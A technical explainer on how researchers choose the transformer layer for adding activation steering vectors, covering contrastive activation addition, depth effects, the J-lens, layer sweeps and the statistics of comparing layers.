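# Choosing the layer for a steering vector

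## What a steering vector is and what choosing its layer involves

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's activations, the intermediate values it computes between prompt and answer, to make a behaviour more or less likely. The behaviour may be refusing a request, agreeing with whatever the user believes, or writing in a certain style. The model's weights and the prompt stay the same. A language model is a stack of layers, usually several dozen, and researchers must choose where in the stack to add the vector. A vector that strongly shifts the answers when added at one layer may have almost no effect at another, or ruin the text.

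### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are decoder-only transformers, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model first looks up a vector for each token of the input, the token's embedding. These vectors then pass through the layers in order. A layer has two parts: an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network (FFN), which works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of ways to find and alter a model's internal mechanisms, write one layer's work as two additions, leaving out the normalisation steps for simplicity:

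m = h + attention(h)

h(next) = m + FFN(m)

The running vector h is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that at any depth it equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. The paper describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. What one layer adds stays there for later layers to use unless some layer cancels it. Steering depends on this, because a vector that a researcher adds at some layer enters the same sum, and every later layer takes it as input just as it takes the output of the layers below.

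The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. In Hugging Face's default configuration for a seven-billion-parameter Llama, each token's vector has 4096 numbers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix, the unembedding, to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary (32,000 in the same configuration). A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

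### Computing the vector

The standard recipe starts from contrastive pairs, texts that differ in whether they show the behaviour. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, a paper that later work often cites under the name Rimsky, built theirs from multiple-choice questions. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The positive text ends with the letter of the answer that accepts the change, the negative text with the letter of the answer that refuses it, and the rest is identical. They ran both texts through the model, recorded the residual stream at the answer letter, subtracted the negative activation from the positive one, and averaged the differences over all pairs:

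v = mean(h+) − mean(h−)

This is the mean-difference vector, and the whole method is called contrastive activation addition (CAA). One pass of a text through the model yields its activations at every layer, so the same set of pairs gives a separate v for each layer with almost no extra computation.

Three pairs in a stream of two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Pair | h+ (shows the behaviour) | h− (does not) | Difference |
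| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (2, 2) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (4, 4) | (1, 4) | (3, 0) |
| 3 | (3, 3) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Mean | (3, 3) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |

The steering vector at this layer is (2, 1). At another layer, the same six texts would give six different points, and so a vector with a different direction and length.

An earlier method, Activation Addition, takes its vector from a single pair (*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, 2026). In the table, the second pair alone would give (3, 0), which fits that pair perfectly but the third one badly. Averaging over many examples cancels out variation unrelated to the behaviour (*Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, 2026). In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) proved that, of all constant shifts, the mean difference gives the smallest average squared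 distance between each shifted negative activation and its positive partner. In the table, the squared distances add up to 4 for the mean difference, (2, 1), and to 10 for (3, 0). Im and Li also tested the mean difference against vectors from principal component analysis and from a trained classifier, all at layer 13 of a Llama chat model, and it gave the highest accuracy on all seven behaviours.

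Their theorem concerns distances within one layer, and the proof does not cover how later layers process the shift. Every layer therefore has a vector that is optimal in this sense, including layers where adding it achieves nothing.

The token position where the activations are read also matters. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied only the source text and the reading position on three models. Activations from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour gave an average success rate of 0.476, compared with 0.198 for activations averaged over an answer that showed the behaviour. Layer comparisons are therefore not directly comparable with each other if they read activations at different positions.

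### Adding it back, and what the coefficient means

To steer, one picks a layer and replaces its activation h during generation by

h' = h + αv

where α, the steering coefficient, sets the size and sign of the push. Take h = (1, 0) in the toy example. With α = 1 it becomes (3, 1), with α = 2 it becomes (5, 2), and with α = −1, which steers away from the behaviour, it becomes (−1, −1). Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token position after the user's prompt. Others add it at one position only.

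The same coefficient α can produce pushes of different sizes in different papers, because papers scale their vectors differently. Panickssery and colleagues equalised vector lengths across behaviours but kept the natural differences between layers. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) gives every vector length one, so α alone sets the size of the push. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) measures α in standard deviations of the model's own activations along the steering direction. The stated reason is that raw vector lengths varied more than a hundredfold across layers, and that a push of fixed length is large in one model and negligible in another.

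In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) argue that a mean-difference vector already has a suitable size relative to the activations it came from, so a coefficient of 1 means the same at every layer. But the residual stream generally grows in length from layer to layer, and different layers may need different coefficients. Panickssery and colleagues therefore warn that testing all layers at one constant coefficient could have skewed their own result about which layer is best. Their caution seems right. Using a coefficient of 1 throughout makes the comparison reasonable, but it does not show that each layer performs best at that coefficient.

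### Source layer, injection layer and layer numbers

One computes the steering vector v from activations at the source layer and adds it at the injection layer. Most methods use the same layer for both. For example, *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) computes a separate vector for each layer of the 7B, 13B and 70B models and adds each vector at the layer it came from.

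Mathematically, a vector can be added at a different layer from the one it was taken from, since every layer's stream has the same number of dimensions. Panickssery and colleagues took the vector from layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat and added it at other layers. It still worked, and at some earlier layers it worked better than at layer 13, but the effect dropped steeply from about layer 17. Ye and colleagues search over source layers and injection layers separately. Below, "the layer" means both the source layer and the injection layer, unless the two differ.

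Layer numbers often cause errors because some papers count from 0 and others from 1. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) numbers the layers of Qwen3-1.7B from 0 to 27, while *Nudging Hidden States* (2026), on audio-language models, numbers layers from 1 to L. "Layer 13" is therefore the fourteenth layer in the first paper but the thirteenth in the second.

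According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the list of hidden states that a model returns begins with the output of the embeddings, followed by one entry per layer. If entries and layers are both counted from 0, entry 13 is therefore the output of layer 12. Someone who computes a vector from entry 13 and adds it to the output of layer 13 has accidentally used two different layers. This may do little harm, since vectors from neighbouring layers tend to be similar, but it can explain why two reports of the same result give layer numbers that differ by one.

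A layer number alone is misleading when comparing models of different sizes, even when the numbering convention is clear. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026), which uses a moral-values questionnaire, injects the vector at layer 15 in every model. The study didn't search for the best layer, because earlier work had favoured middle layers. The models have between 28 and 42 layers, so layer 15 is at a relative depth (layer number divided by number of layers) of 0.54 in the shallowest and 0.36 in the deepest.

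### Strength and side effects

The choice of layer affects a steering vector's strength, which is how far the intended behaviour moves for a given push. It also affects the side effects, which are all other changes, such as lost fluency, lost knowledge and altered answers to unrelated prompts. In the Norwegian study, a vector meant to raise one model's loyalty score raised it by 5.7 points at a coefficient of 5, but also raised authority by 8.4 and purity by 5.9. A layer can produce a strong effect and still be a poor choice, so measures of side effects should be used alongside the measures of strength that follow.

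For questions with two fixed answers, the behaviour is usually measured by the logit difference, which is the log-probability of the answer that shows the behaviour minus that of the opposite answer. This equals the difference between the two answers' logits, because the softmax divides the exponentials of both by the same total. A value of 0 means the two answers are equally probable, and a positive value means the answer that shows the behaviour is more probable.

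Suppose that the toy layer is the last one before the output, and that the output matrix gives a logit difference of 1 × (first coordinate) − 0.5 × (second coordinate). For h = (1, 0) the difference is 1, so if only the two answers are possible, the behaviour has a probability of 0.73. Each unit of α adds 2 − 0.5 = 1.5:

| α | Steered activation | Logit difference | Probability of the behaviour |
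| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | (−1, −1) | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| 1 | (3, 1) | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| 2 | (5, 2) | 4.0 | 0.98 |

The logit difference rises in a straight line while the probability flattens near 1. Tan and colleagues preferred the logit difference because they expected it to change more linearly with the activations.

They then defined steerability as the slope of the least-squares line through the mean logit differences at a range of coefficients. Their experiments used seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. In the toy case the slope is exactly 1.5. In a real model with the vector added at an earlier layer, the later layers transform its effect before it reaches the output, so the points need not lie on a line and the slope cannot be read directly from v. A slope near zero means that the vector has little effect, and a negative slope means that it shifts the logit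 difference in the opposite direction to the one intended.

Averages can hide such reversals. Tan and colleagues also computed the slope for each question separately, over 40 datasets, and in several of them the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the questions. A single slope can also mislead when the effect changes direction between coefficients. Panickssery and colleagues report the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour in Llama 2 13B Chat, at coefficients of −1, 0 and 1. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, it went from 0.45 to 0.57 to 0.83. For sycophancy, it went from 0.56 to 0.63 to 0.60. A line through the three sycophancy values slopes slightly upwards, even though the model was less sycophantic with the vector added than without it.

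Free-form answers have no fixed pair of options to compare, so researchers have a second language model, the judge, rate them. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 10 for how much of the behaviour it showed, but noted that such scores can depend on the wording of the judge's instructions. Ye and colleagues had their judge label, yes or no, whether each answer showed the target behaviour and whether it was still normal, readable text. They counted a success only when both held, so their measure of strength includes a crude check for side effects.

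A layer chosen for steering free-form answers should be tested on free-form answers, even though multiple-choice questions are easier to score because they need no judge. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on five behaviours in three models, and they caution that conclusions from single-token answers do not necessarily carry over to longer text.

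### The size of the search

One set of contrastive pairs yields a candidate vector for every layer, so there are 32 candidates in Llama 2 7B and 80 in Llama 2 70B, and nobody knows beforehand which will work best. Computing them is quick, and Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on a single GPU to generate a vector. Testing them takes longer because each candidate needs its own steered runs, usually at several coefficients.

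Hundia and colleagues tested 22 layers at five coefficients each, or 110 steered runs for one behaviour in one model. With the 32 validation prompts set aside for free-form generation, a full search requires generating and judging 3,520 answers. They add that the best layer often differs between behaviours and between models, so the search has to be repeated for each combination. Their five behaviours and three models bring the total to 1,650 runs. Letting the source and injection layers vary independently over the same 22 layers would raise the count for one behaviour in one model from 110 to 2,420.

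## Why the same method works at one depth and fails at another

A steering vector works only if the activations at the source layer represent the behaviour and the layers above the injection layer turn the added vector into different words. How well each condition holds varies with depth.

### What the source layer contains

In the earliest layers, the residual stream holds little more than the identity of each token. For example, the multiple-choice pairs of Panickssery and colleagues differ only in the final answer letter. Before the first layer, the activation at that letter is the embedding of "A" or "B", so each pair contributes either e(A) − e(B) or e(B) − e(A). If each letter marks the behaviour equally often, the mean difference is zero. The vector can represent the behaviour only after attention has added information about the answer the letter refers to.

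In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) measured how much usable information each layer holds. They used each layer's output as a text embedding, a vector meant to summarise a text, and scored it on 32 tasks such as classification and clustering. The models included two families of decoder-only transformers (Pythia and Llama 3), the encoder model BERT, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near mid-depth.

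Their explanation is compression. In Pythia, the token vectors of a prompt vary along fewer directions towards the middle layers, which they interpret as discarding low-level detail while keeping the meaning. The last layers may then specialise too much in predicting the next token. They also compared five image models. The four that do not predict an image piece by piece kept improving up to the last layer, while AIM, which predicts image patches in sequence, peaked in the middle as language models do. This suggests that next-token training is the cause, although five image models are limited evidence.

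The direction that represents a concept also changes with depth. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steering vectors built the same way at distant layers are close to orthogonal, with a cosine similarity near 0 (identical directions would have a similarity of 1). One exception is the vector for a risk-taking persona, which keeps a similarity of about 0.4 to 0.5 across 14 to 16 layers. A vector that works at its source layer may therefore work poorly at a much later one.

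Skean and colleagues did not test steering, and a layer whose activations are easy to read is not necessarily a good layer to steer. In *Stories in Space* (2026), for example, the steering experiments use layer 9, where linear probes (simple classifiers trained on the activations) were close to their best for every topic tested. Adding the probe's direction at a single layer did not change the model's behaviour. The probes detected the shift at the steered layer, but it disappeared within a few layers. Steering a range of layers did change the output.

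### What later layers do with the push

When a contrastive vector fails at some layer, either the vector is poor or no push at that layer could have worked. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, separated the two by training the vector instead of extracting it. They froze the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, added one vector at one layer, and adjusted it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer to a maths problem. They repeated this at each of the 28 layers, numbered from 0. A selection of the results, as mean accuracy on six maths benchmarks, looks like this:

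| Where the trained vector is added | Mean accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Nowhere (original model) | 14.3 |
| Layer 0 | 35.1 |
| Layer 7 | 37.3 |
| Layer 16 | 40.1 |
| Layer 22 | 35.5 |
| Layer 23 | 20.9 |
| Layer 24 | 21.1 |
| Layer 25 | 38.2 |
| Layer 27 (last) | 29.4 |
| All layers at once | 42.9 |

Every layer except 23, 24 and 27 scored between 35.1 and 40.1, with scores peaking only slightly in the middle. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern. Its accuracy rose from 11.7 without steering to 21.0 with a vector at layer 0, 24.7 at layer 9 and 21.2 at layer 21.

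Surprisingly, adding a vector at layer 0 recovered about 70% of the improvement from retraining the whole Qwen model, even though the residual stream can hold very little about mathematical reasoning after a single layer. So a concept has to be present at the source layer, but apparently not at the injection layer. This fits the transplant experiment of Panickssery and colleagues, in which a vector from layer 13 worked better at some earlier layers than at layer 13 itself. When an ordinary contrastive vector from an early layer fails, the vector's poor quality is probably a large part of the reason. However, behaviours other than mathematical reasoning may be more sensitive to the injection layer.

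Sinii and colleagues found that a steering vector's effect at later layers does not match the vectors trained there. They recorded the shift that each vector caused at every later layer, and this shift soon became nearly orthogonal to the vector trained at that layer. The shifts for different tokens also spread out with depth. One layer on, their cosine similarity to their average was at least 0.8. It then fell, but always stayed above 0.3.

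Orthogonal vectors can still produce the same behaviour, so the researchers also trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be orthogonal to the original ones. Neither matched the original's accuracy. The researchers concluded that steering at different layers relies on different learned mechanisms.

A steering vector added at the last layer changes the logits directly, because no later layer processes it, and so it favours the same tokens at every step. In Qwen, it mainly made the answer more likely to start with the word "To". When the researchers appended "To" to each prompt without steering the model, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector. In Llama, the favoured word was "Step" and the effect was weaker. A last-layer vector can therefore raise a benchmark score mostly by changing the first word of the answer.

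Sinii and colleagues trace the collapse at layers 23 and 24 to the normalisation step at the input of layer 25. This cause is local and unrelated to relative depth, so steering still works well at the layers on either side.

In some models, later layers also undo an early push. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which produce text by gradually cleaning up a noisy draft, and steers their internal estimate of how far the cleaning has progressed. After a push at layer 6, probes in the final blocks gave almost the same readings as without it. Only pushes towards extreme values left a lasting difference. The fading resembles what *Stories in Space* describes, though these are not ordinary next-token models.

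Late injection has a different problem. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half changed them much less than skipping one in the first half. When they skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect only at later tokens, most layers in the second half had almost no influence.

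They then applied the logit lens, which passes an intermediate layer's activations through the model's final output projection to show which next token those activations would predict. These predictions began to match the model's final prediction at about the depth where the influence on later tokens faded. Layers beyond that depth seem mainly to refine the current prediction. A vector added that late can still change the next word, and can do so repeatedly because steering usually acts at every generated token, but it has less opportunity to change how the model represents the task.

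Examples of steered text also suggest that depth matters. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) steers the level of thinking in an answer, for instance from listing facts towards analysis. Steering at layers 5 and 10 shifted the text coherently, whereas steering at layers 15 and 20 tended to produce malformed output. This comparison comes from reading sample outputs, so it illustrates the pattern but does not measure it.

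### How the size of the push changes with depth

The norm (length) of the residual stream usually grows with depth. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, found exponential growth in all the models they tested, from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families. The rate varies a good deal between models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B over the layers it analyses.

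Suppose a steering vector has norm 5. Its length is 25% of the stream's at an earlier layer where the stream has norm 20, but only 5% at a later layer where the stream has norm 100. This ratio matters because attention blocks and feed-forward networks read a normalised copy of the stream, which mainly preserves its direction. If the vector is perpendicular to the stream, adding it turns the stream by about 14 degrees at the earlier layer and about 3 degrees at the later one. The same α is therefore a much weaker intervention at the later layer, unless α scales with the stream's norm.

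The growth also dilutes a vector that was added early. Its 5 units stay in the stream, but if the stream later reaches norm 100, they are again only 5% of it. An early injection therefore has no advantage over a late one on the direct path to the output. Its advantage comes from the layers between the two injection points, which process the vector while it is still relatively large and can add to its effect.

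Mean-difference vectors may grow along with the stream, which complicates this argument. If the vector from the later layer has norm 25, it again makes up 25% of a stream of norm 100. Vu and Nguyen computed the difference between harmful and harmless requests after the normalisation step, which already removes most of the stream's growth. The refusal direction still strengthened through the early and middle layers, peaked at an intermediate depth and weakened slightly afterwards. This suggests that the raw difference grows faster than the stream up to that depth and slightly slower after it. The inference is rough, since each normalisation step also multiplies the activations by learned weights. Still, norm growth is a strong argument against late layers when every vector has the same length, but a weaker one when the vectors keep their natural lengths.

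Some newer designs change how the stream's norm grows with depth. Layer-Norm Scaling, as *LayerRoPE* (2026) explains, multiplies the normalised input of each block at layer ℓ by 1/√(ℓ+1). At layer 24 the factor is one fifth, which reduces what late layers add. *LayerRoPE*'s own method does the reverse, raising the stream's variance to 4 to 100 times that of the underlying model. Anyone steering an unfamiliar model should measure the norms instead of assuming they follow the usual curve.

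### The J-lens and its three blocks

In 2026 Anthropic researchers introduced a way to measure how each layer influences the output, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change in one vector changes another. Here the first vector is the residual stream h(ℓ) at layer ℓ and the second is the stream at the final layer:

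J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

J(ℓ) is an average over a thousand prompts, over token positions, and over the effects on the current and all later tokens. Adding a small αv at layer ℓ shifts the final residual stream by about α J(ℓ)v on average, and multiplying this shift by the unembedding converts it into a change in the logits. Replacing J(ℓ) with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

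For every token in the vocabulary, the J-lens also gives a direction at each layer that makes the model more disposed to produce that token, now or later. Comparing the geometry of these directions between layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers found three blocks:

| Block | Approximate relative depth | What the J-lens finds there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early ("sensory") | 0 to 0.38 | Mostly noise |
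| Middle ("workspace") | 0.38 to 0.92 | Abstract concepts that persist over many tokens |
| Final ("motor") | 0.92 to 1 | The token the model is about to produce |

The middle block also responds more strongly to J-lens directions. *Verbalizable Representations* fed single directions into each layer's feed-forward network and compared the size of the output with that for random directions. For J-lens directions, the ratio was about 1 in the early block, rose to roughly 10 in the middle and fell again near the end. This is one reason steering should work well in the middle block, where the network amplifies the kind of direction that can change what the model says.

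The J-lens finds nothing in the early block, but that may be because it works badly at that depth, as the Anthropic paper acknowledges. An experiment that didn't use the lens supports the boundary at the end of this block. The researchers replaced a country name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers the activation followed the mixture smoothly, but from a relative depth of about 0.38 it switched sharply to one country or the other.

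Early layers can influence the output even when the lens gives a weak reading there. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds larger Jacobian effects from early layers, since many later computations depend on them, while late layers act through short paths to the output. The trained vector at layer 0 in Qwen shows that steering can exploit this early influence, but early layers seem to lack a readable concept from which to take the vector.

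The upper edge of the useful range may lie well below 0.92. Elie's *J-space, open models* (2026) applied a version of the J-lens to six open models and measured how much of a small push at one token reaches the next. In every model, the share that got through dropped sharply at a relative depth of about 0.6 to 0.7, and it was only 3% to 6% at the deepest layers. An AI agent ran nearly all of these experiments and wrote them up, and Elie claims no expertise in the field, so the results are weak evidence on their own. But they agree fairly well with the layer-skipping results of Csordás and colleagues, who used a different method and put the change near the middle.

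### The expected layer curve and its exceptions

A mean-difference vector added at its own source layer should therefore steer weakly in the first layers, where the difference contains little of the behaviour, and better once the model represents the concept. Its effect should decline when the remaining layers mostly refine the next token, and the decline should start at an earlier layer if all vectors have the same length. If the lower edge is at 0.38 of the model's depth and the upper edge at 0.6 to 0.7, the best layers of a 32-layer model would lie between about 12 and 22. These edges are only approximate, since the steep drop that Panickssery and colleagues saw from layer 17 falls inside the range. There is some evidence that the range carries over to other model sizes. When Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps between a shallow and a deep Qwen model, layers at the same relative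 depth matched best.

The hump should flatten or move when one of its causes is absent. Trained vectors do not depend on what the source layer contains, and their curve is much flatter. Behaviours that are mainly a matter of word choice may respond to steering near the output, and some concepts steer only at late layers.

The best layer also depends on which tokens receive the vector. *Line of Sight* (2025) found that vectors added at the image tokens of a vision-language model lost their effect with depth. To find out why, the researchers set the stream at all image tokens to zero, one layer at a time. This ruined the output in early layers but made almost no difference after layer 12, because the model had already moved the information elsewhere. Adding a vector at those tokens after layer 12 therefore changes activations that the model hardly uses any more, even if they still represent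 the image clearly.

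## Testing candidate layers on held-out questions

The most direct way to find a good layer is to steer at each one in turn and measure the result. The simplest layer sweep uses the same steering coefficient at every layer.

### The procedure

1. Split the questions into a training, a validation and a test part.
2. Compute a steering vector at every layer from the training questions.
3. Add each vector at its own layer and score the validation questions. Use the same coefficient at every layer, then repeat with the opposite sign and once without steering.
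4. Plot the score against the layer number and choose a layer from the curve.
5. Steer at the chosen layer on the test questions and report that score.

Most of Tan and colleagues' datasets had 1,000 questions, which they split into 400 for training, 100 for validation and 500 for testing. Hundia and colleagues used 300, 50 and 50, and used the test questions only to report the final accuracy. Both texts of a contrastive pair belong in the same set, as do rewordings of the same question. Otherwise the validation score partly measures how well the vector fits questions used to compute it.

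The run with the opposite sign matters when the model already shows the behaviour in most of its answers. If the rate is 95%, positive steering can add at most 5 points at any layer, so the curve across layers looks flat. The gap between the scores at α = 1 and α = −1 is more informative. Panickssery and colleagues used these two values when they swept the layers of Llama 2 Chat.

Researchers also differ in how they pick a layer from the curve. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, take the layer with the highest mean steerability for each behaviour. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) takes the layer with the most balanced effect in the two directions. These rules can select different layers. Suppose a model shows a behaviour in 50% of its answers. Steering moves this to 80% or 45% at layer 12, depending on the sign, and to 66% or 34% at layer 14.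 Layer 12 has the wider gap (35 points against 32) but hardly reduces the behaviour, so it suits someone who only wants more of it. Layer 14 is better for someone who needs both directions.

Some tasks are scored on several measures. For generated code, *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* ranks every layer on five measures, such as whether the code runs, and picks the layer with the best average rank. The ranking uses a 10% sample of each dataset. Averaging ranks puts different measures on one scale but discards the size of the differences. When several layers are nearly tied, much of their order is due to chance.

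### What the sweeps found

The results of the best-known sweep, by Panickssery and colleagues, changed between versions of the paper. An early version reported the strongest steering at layers 15 to 17 in both Llama 2 7B Chat and 13B Chat. In the final version, which tested all layers on 50 held-out questions per behaviour, steering worked best at layer 13 and adjacent layers in the 7B model and at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model.

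Tan and colleagues then tested every layer on a much wider range of behaviours. The best layer was the same for many of the datasets they plotted, so they used a single layer for each model in all later experiments.

| Sweep | Model | Layers in model | Best layer | Relative depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panickssery and colleagues, final version | Llama 2 7B Chat | 32 | 13 and neighbours | 0.41 |
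| Panickssery and colleagues, final version | Llama 2 13B Chat | 40 | 14 or 15 | 0.35 to 0.38 |
| Tan and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | 32 | 13 | 0.41 |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen 1.5 14B Chat | 40 | 21 | 0.53 |
| Tan and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | 80 | 30 | 0.38 |
| Tan and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B IT | 26 | 14 | 0.54 |

All of these layers lie between 0.35 and 0.54 of the model's depth, in the lower part of the range that the studies of model internals suggest. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the questions were multiple-choice.

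Behaviours that barely respond to steering at the shared best layer might need a different layer. Tan and colleagues tested this by repeating the sweep on the datasets with the worst results in Llama 2 7B and Qwen. The best layer stayed the same for almost all of them, so the wrong layer is not the main reason those behaviours respond poorly. However, Gadgil and colleagues found that the best layer varies from one question to the next, so using a single layer per behaviour is still a compromise.

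*Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024), which trains its vectors instead of averaging differences, steers the same Llama model at layer 15. It took this number from the sweep by Panickssery and colleagues, and the number matches the early version of their paper. *Personalized Steering* also found layer 15 best in its own comparison, while its sweep of Mistral 7B pointed to layer 13. Different counting conventions could account for one layer of the gap between 13 and 15, and trained vectors may work best at a different layer. But the simplest explanation is that layers 13, 14 and 15 steer almost equally well, so small changes in the questions or the method can change which one comes first. In that case, all three are sound choices.

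### How many questions separate two layers

A score from 50 questions is only a rough estimate. If a share p of the answers shows the behaviour, the standard error of that share over n questions is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.5 and n = 50, this formula gives a standard error of 0.07, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.14 in each direction. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies the same formula to HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems, and gets 0.04 for a model that solves half of them.

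If two layers were scored on separate sets of 50 questions, the standard error of the difference would be √2 × 0.07, or 0.10. But a sweep tests every layer on the same questions, so an unusually easy set raises both layers' scores and its effect largely cancels in the difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends paired analysis, which uses the difference in scores on each question. Pairing reduces the standard error as long as the two layers' scores are positively correlated, as those of neighbouring layers almost certainly are.

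With yes/no scores, only the questions on which the two layers disagree contribute to the difference. Let a be the share of questions where only the first layer produces the behaviour, and b the share where only the second does. Then

difference = a − b

SE = √((a + b − (a − b)²) / n)

Suppose layers 13 and 14 both succeed on 26 of 50 questions and both fail on 19. Layer 13 alone succeeds on 4, and layer 14 alone on 1. The scores are 0.60 and 0.54, a difference of 0.06. The paired standard error of this difference is 0.044, less than half the 0.099 that testing each layer on a separate set of 50 questions would give. Even so, the 95% interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.15, so this sweep does not show that layer 13 is better.

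The next table gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the 5% significance level. It assumes success rates near 0.5 and, for the paired column, layers that disagree on 10% of the questions.

| True difference | Separate questions for each layer | Same questions for both layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06 | about 1,090 per layer | about 210 |
| 0.04 | about 2,450 per layer | about 480 |
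| 0.02 | about 9,800 per layer | about 1,950 |

A validation set of 50 or 100 questions can distinguish a good layer from a useless one, but it cannot reliably rank neighbouring layers near the best one when their scores are almost equal. If two layers' true scores differ by 0.02 and both are tested on the same 50 questions, the worse layer scores higher about a quarter of the time, and the two tie about a sixth of the time.

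Few people have 2,000 validation questions for one behaviour, and few need them, since choosing a layer that is 2 points worse makes little difference. It is more sensible to treat layers as tied with the top one if their paired difference from it is within about two standard errors. One can then choose among the tied layers by comparing their side effects, or take one from the middle of the group, where being off by one layer does the least harm.

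Someone who wants one layer for several behaviours can pool the questions, provided that the behaviours' curves have similar shapes. For example, seven behaviours with 50 questions each give 350 questions. The logit difference also gives more information than a yes/no score, because it captures shifts towards an answer that don't change which answer the model picks. The paired standard error is then the standard deviation of the per-question differences divided by √n.

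For free-form answers, the randomness of text generation is a second source of noise. Generating several answers per question and averaging their scores reduces it. In one example in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, averaging over 36 predictions makes it possible to detect effects about a quarter as large. The gain depends on how much of the noise comes from generation, because generating more answers doesn't make the set of questions more representative.

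These formulas assume that the questions are independent. Twenty rewordings of five questions contain much less information than twenty separate questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions, with all their rewordings, to estimate its errors. It also cites a finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Where a published layer curve has error bars, they may therefore be too narrow.

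### Why the winning layer looks better than it is

The highest point on a noisy curve is usually there partly by luck. For example, ten layers might all have a true success rate of 0.60. If they are scored on the same 50 questions and each pair of layers disagrees on 10% of them, the highest score will average about 0.65. The extra 5 points come entirely from picking the maximum, and they disappear on new questions. The test questions in step 5 are there to remove this selection bias.

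Panickssery and colleagues chose their layer and reported their results on the same held-out questions, so their reported effects are probably slightly inflated. The inflation should be small, because they chose one layer for all seven behaviours instead of the best layer for each. Tan and colleagues later used a separate validation set and also found that layer 13 was best in the 7B model, which is stronger evidence than the original sweep alone.

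Selection bias is more serious when researchers choose the layer using the same effect they want to demonstrate. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards a topic unrelated to the user's question. They counted how often a model interrupted itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and then gave a better answer. Llama 3.3 70B did this in 3.8% of its answers, and four smaller models each did it in less than 1%.

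McKenzie and colleagues took their steering directions from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into many features, each with its own direction. Training one takes a lot of compute, so researchers mostly use published ones, which often cover only a few layers. The team aimed for a relative depth of about 0.6 in every model, but for Gemma 2 27B they could only choose between layers 10, 22 and 34. They ran all experiments at layers 22 and 34 and kept layer 22 because self-corrections were more frequent there. For Llama 3.3 70B, the autoencoder was trained on layer 50, but they added its directions at layer 33, where the results were clearer.

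| Model | Injection layer | Relative depth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22 | 0.48 |

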